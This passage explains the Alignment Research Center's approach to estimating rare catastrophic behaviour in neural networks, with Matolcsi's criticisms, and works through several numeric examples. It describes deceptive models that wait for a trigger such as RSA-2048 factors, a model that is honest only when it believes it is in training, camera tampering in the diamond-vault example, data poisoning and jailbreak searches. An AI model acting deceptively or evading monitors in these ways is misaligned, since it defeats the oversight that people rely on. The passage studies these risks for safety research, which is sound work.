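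(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

But the three properties probably aren't independent. An angry person may well write something that is false, pointless and cruel in the same message. If one extremely untrue prompt in 20 also has the other two properties, the true probability is 10⁻⁵, more than a million times the estimate. There would still be about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 prompts had all three, so the sample probably wouldn't reveal the error. The correlation could also be negative, and then the estimate would be too high.

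Counting each property only twice also adds some uncertainty, since a count of two has a relative error of about 70%. This changes the answer by a factor of a few, which is small compared with the effect of the correlation.

A perfect account of the model wouldn't help, because the correlation comes from how people write the prompts. Using a second network to generate the prompts would make the question purely mathematical, since D would then be another program to analyze. But that network would have to learn from real prompts how often the properties occur together, and 10,000 prompts contain very little information about that.

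### Knowing as much as the model

ARC replies that an estimator doesn't need more information about the inputs than the model has. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the correlation is somewhere in its weights, and a good explanation should capture it. ARC is willing for the estimator to miss correlations that the model hasn't learned.

This makes sense for deliberate harm, because a model that is waiting for an opportunity must have some expectation that it will come. The Alignment Research Center wants the estimate to include that expectation whenever the model knows that it will encounter an input on which it would act catastrophically. If the RSA-2048 model expects someone to publish the factors within ten years, the estimate should reflect that expectation rather than the testers' odds of guessing a prime.

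The reply is much weaker for accidents. Matolcsi finds it reasonable, but doubts that a model usually "knows" how often some odd prompt will make it turn hostile. If it doesn't, an estimator that only has to match what the model "knows" would not help a company that wants to know how often this will happen.

ARC also argues that the standard should be achievable. Default estimates fail when training selected the network, but training itself has to run in a limited amount of time. ARC calls this an "existence proof" that an efficient process can have the information a better estimate needs. This is one reason ARC wants to build the explanation alongside the network.

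In the 1/(2N) example, someone who watched the supplier plant the bad input would immediately estimate p as 1/N, while someone given only the finished function and a correct description of every part could not improve on an estimate of 1/(2N). So a network's history can contain information about p that is infeasible to recover from the network itself.

*Competing with sampling*, by the Alignment Research Center, illustrates how much it can help to know how the weights were chosen. Suppose each setting of the weights gives an independent random function, and someone picks the setting whose average output is furthest from 50/50. If the weights take up m bits, there are 2ᵐ settings to choose from, and the most extreme one is roughly √m times further from 50/50 than a typical one. A mechanistic estimator that uses only the fact that the function is random will have a squared error about m times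 too large, and will need about m times as much computing time to compensate. For a trillion bits of weights, that is about a trillion times as much. An estimator that also takes into account how the weights were picked can avoid nearly all of this extra time.

Matolcsi objects that nobody has made clear what it means to know "as much as the model". On one reading, it means knowing the probabilities that training left implicit in the weights. People at ARC sometimes spoke of what "SGD knows", meaning stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. After more than a year there, Matolcsi still could not explain what SGD "knows" about the chance that ChatGPT's reply to ten random words ends with "I want to kill you".

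The other reading is clearer. A deceptive model that is planning when to strike may assign a probability to its signal appearing, and one could try to extract that number. But Matolcsi sees no real difference between this and extracting the model's hidden belief about the color of a ball. ARC calls that problem eliciting latent knowledge, and worked on it before turning to tail estimates. The number would also be in the model's activations when it makes its plan, so Matolcsi doesn't see how tracking distributions of activations over many inputs would help find it.

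This is awkward for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because it had hoped to use tail estimation to solve the older problem of extracting what a model knows. In its standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the cameras may show the diamond in place because someone has tampered with them. ARC suggested that even a skilled tamperer might get caught one time in a trillion, so developers could train the system to lower the estimated probability of detectable tampering. If a good tail estimate already requires extracting what the model knows, ARC would have to solve the older problem before it could use tail estimation to solve it.

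### Learning about the data separately

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, gives the standard a more definite meaning. It proposes that whenever the model learns a new fact during training, the fact is also added to the estimator's advice. The fact might be that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, or that a certain position in Go calls for a certain kind of move. The estimate would then account for a harmful plan that relies on such a fact, even if no human knows the fact.

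This answers the first reading fairly well, at least in principle, since "what the model knows" then means whatever training added to it. It less clearly answers the second. A model might not work out the odds of its signal appearing until it is planning, and the estimator would have to reach the same conclusion from the facts it has recorded.

ARC also now plans to learn facts about the data separately, by sampling, and to use mechanistic analysis only for the model. For instance, it would measure how often people ask for homework help and how often they ask for relationship advice. ARC treats the two differently because training has optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while the data hasn't been optimized that way.

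ARC's simplest case is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true average is 0, and the model fails whenever the number is above 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. Ten thousand samples give the average to within about 0.01. If we know the rule inside the model, we can then calculate the failure rate to within about 5%. If we instead ran the same samples through the model and counted failures, we would get zero about 99% of the time, and we would need about 400 million samples to get within 5%.

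The improvement comes from combining an exact account of the model with a good description of the data, but it relies heavily on the description. Suppose one input in 100,000 comes from a different source and is always above 4.75. The true failure rate is then about 11 times the estimate, and the 10,000 samples have about a 90% chance of containing no such input. Sampling reliably shows what is common in the data, but the tail probability may depend on inputs too rare to appear in the samples. Matolcsi's three properties raise the same difficulty.

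The source of a model's training data and prompts isn't always neutral, either. ARC makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Jailbreak searches are another exception, because people choose the prompts for their effect on the model.

The separation also has to avoid wrongly attributing the model's good behavior to the data. A process that generated prompts at random and discarded any on which the model would misbehave would explain a perfect record even if the model were unsafe. ARC's preference for simple facts is meant to rule out explanations like this.

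Every prompt in the 2032 model's training data predates 2032. This fact is simpler and can cause a similar problem, because it alone is enough to explain why the model has behaved well. But if the account of the model is separate from the account of the data, an analyst can keep the account of the model, swap in prompts with later dates, and recalculate p. *Returning to ARC* describes a similar use, predicting when a model will stop being accurate because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

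ARC says it once did not know how to approach this part of the plan, but now has a series of well-defined technical questions that it hasn't yet tried to answer.

### Two different tasks

A complete account of a network and a complete description of its inputs together determine the probability p, but calculating it may be infeasible. Conversely, cumulant propagation estimates tail probabilities in random networks without identifying any mechanisms. Completely reverse engineering a network may therefore leave most of the work of estimating p undone, and vice versa.

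Reverse engineering and probability estimation can still help each other. The Alignment Research Center suggests that interpretability research might supply the list of patterns that cause a catastrophe when all of them are active together. But whether multiplying the patterns' frequencies then gives the probability of a catastrophe may depend on the inputs, as it does for Matolcsi's three properties.
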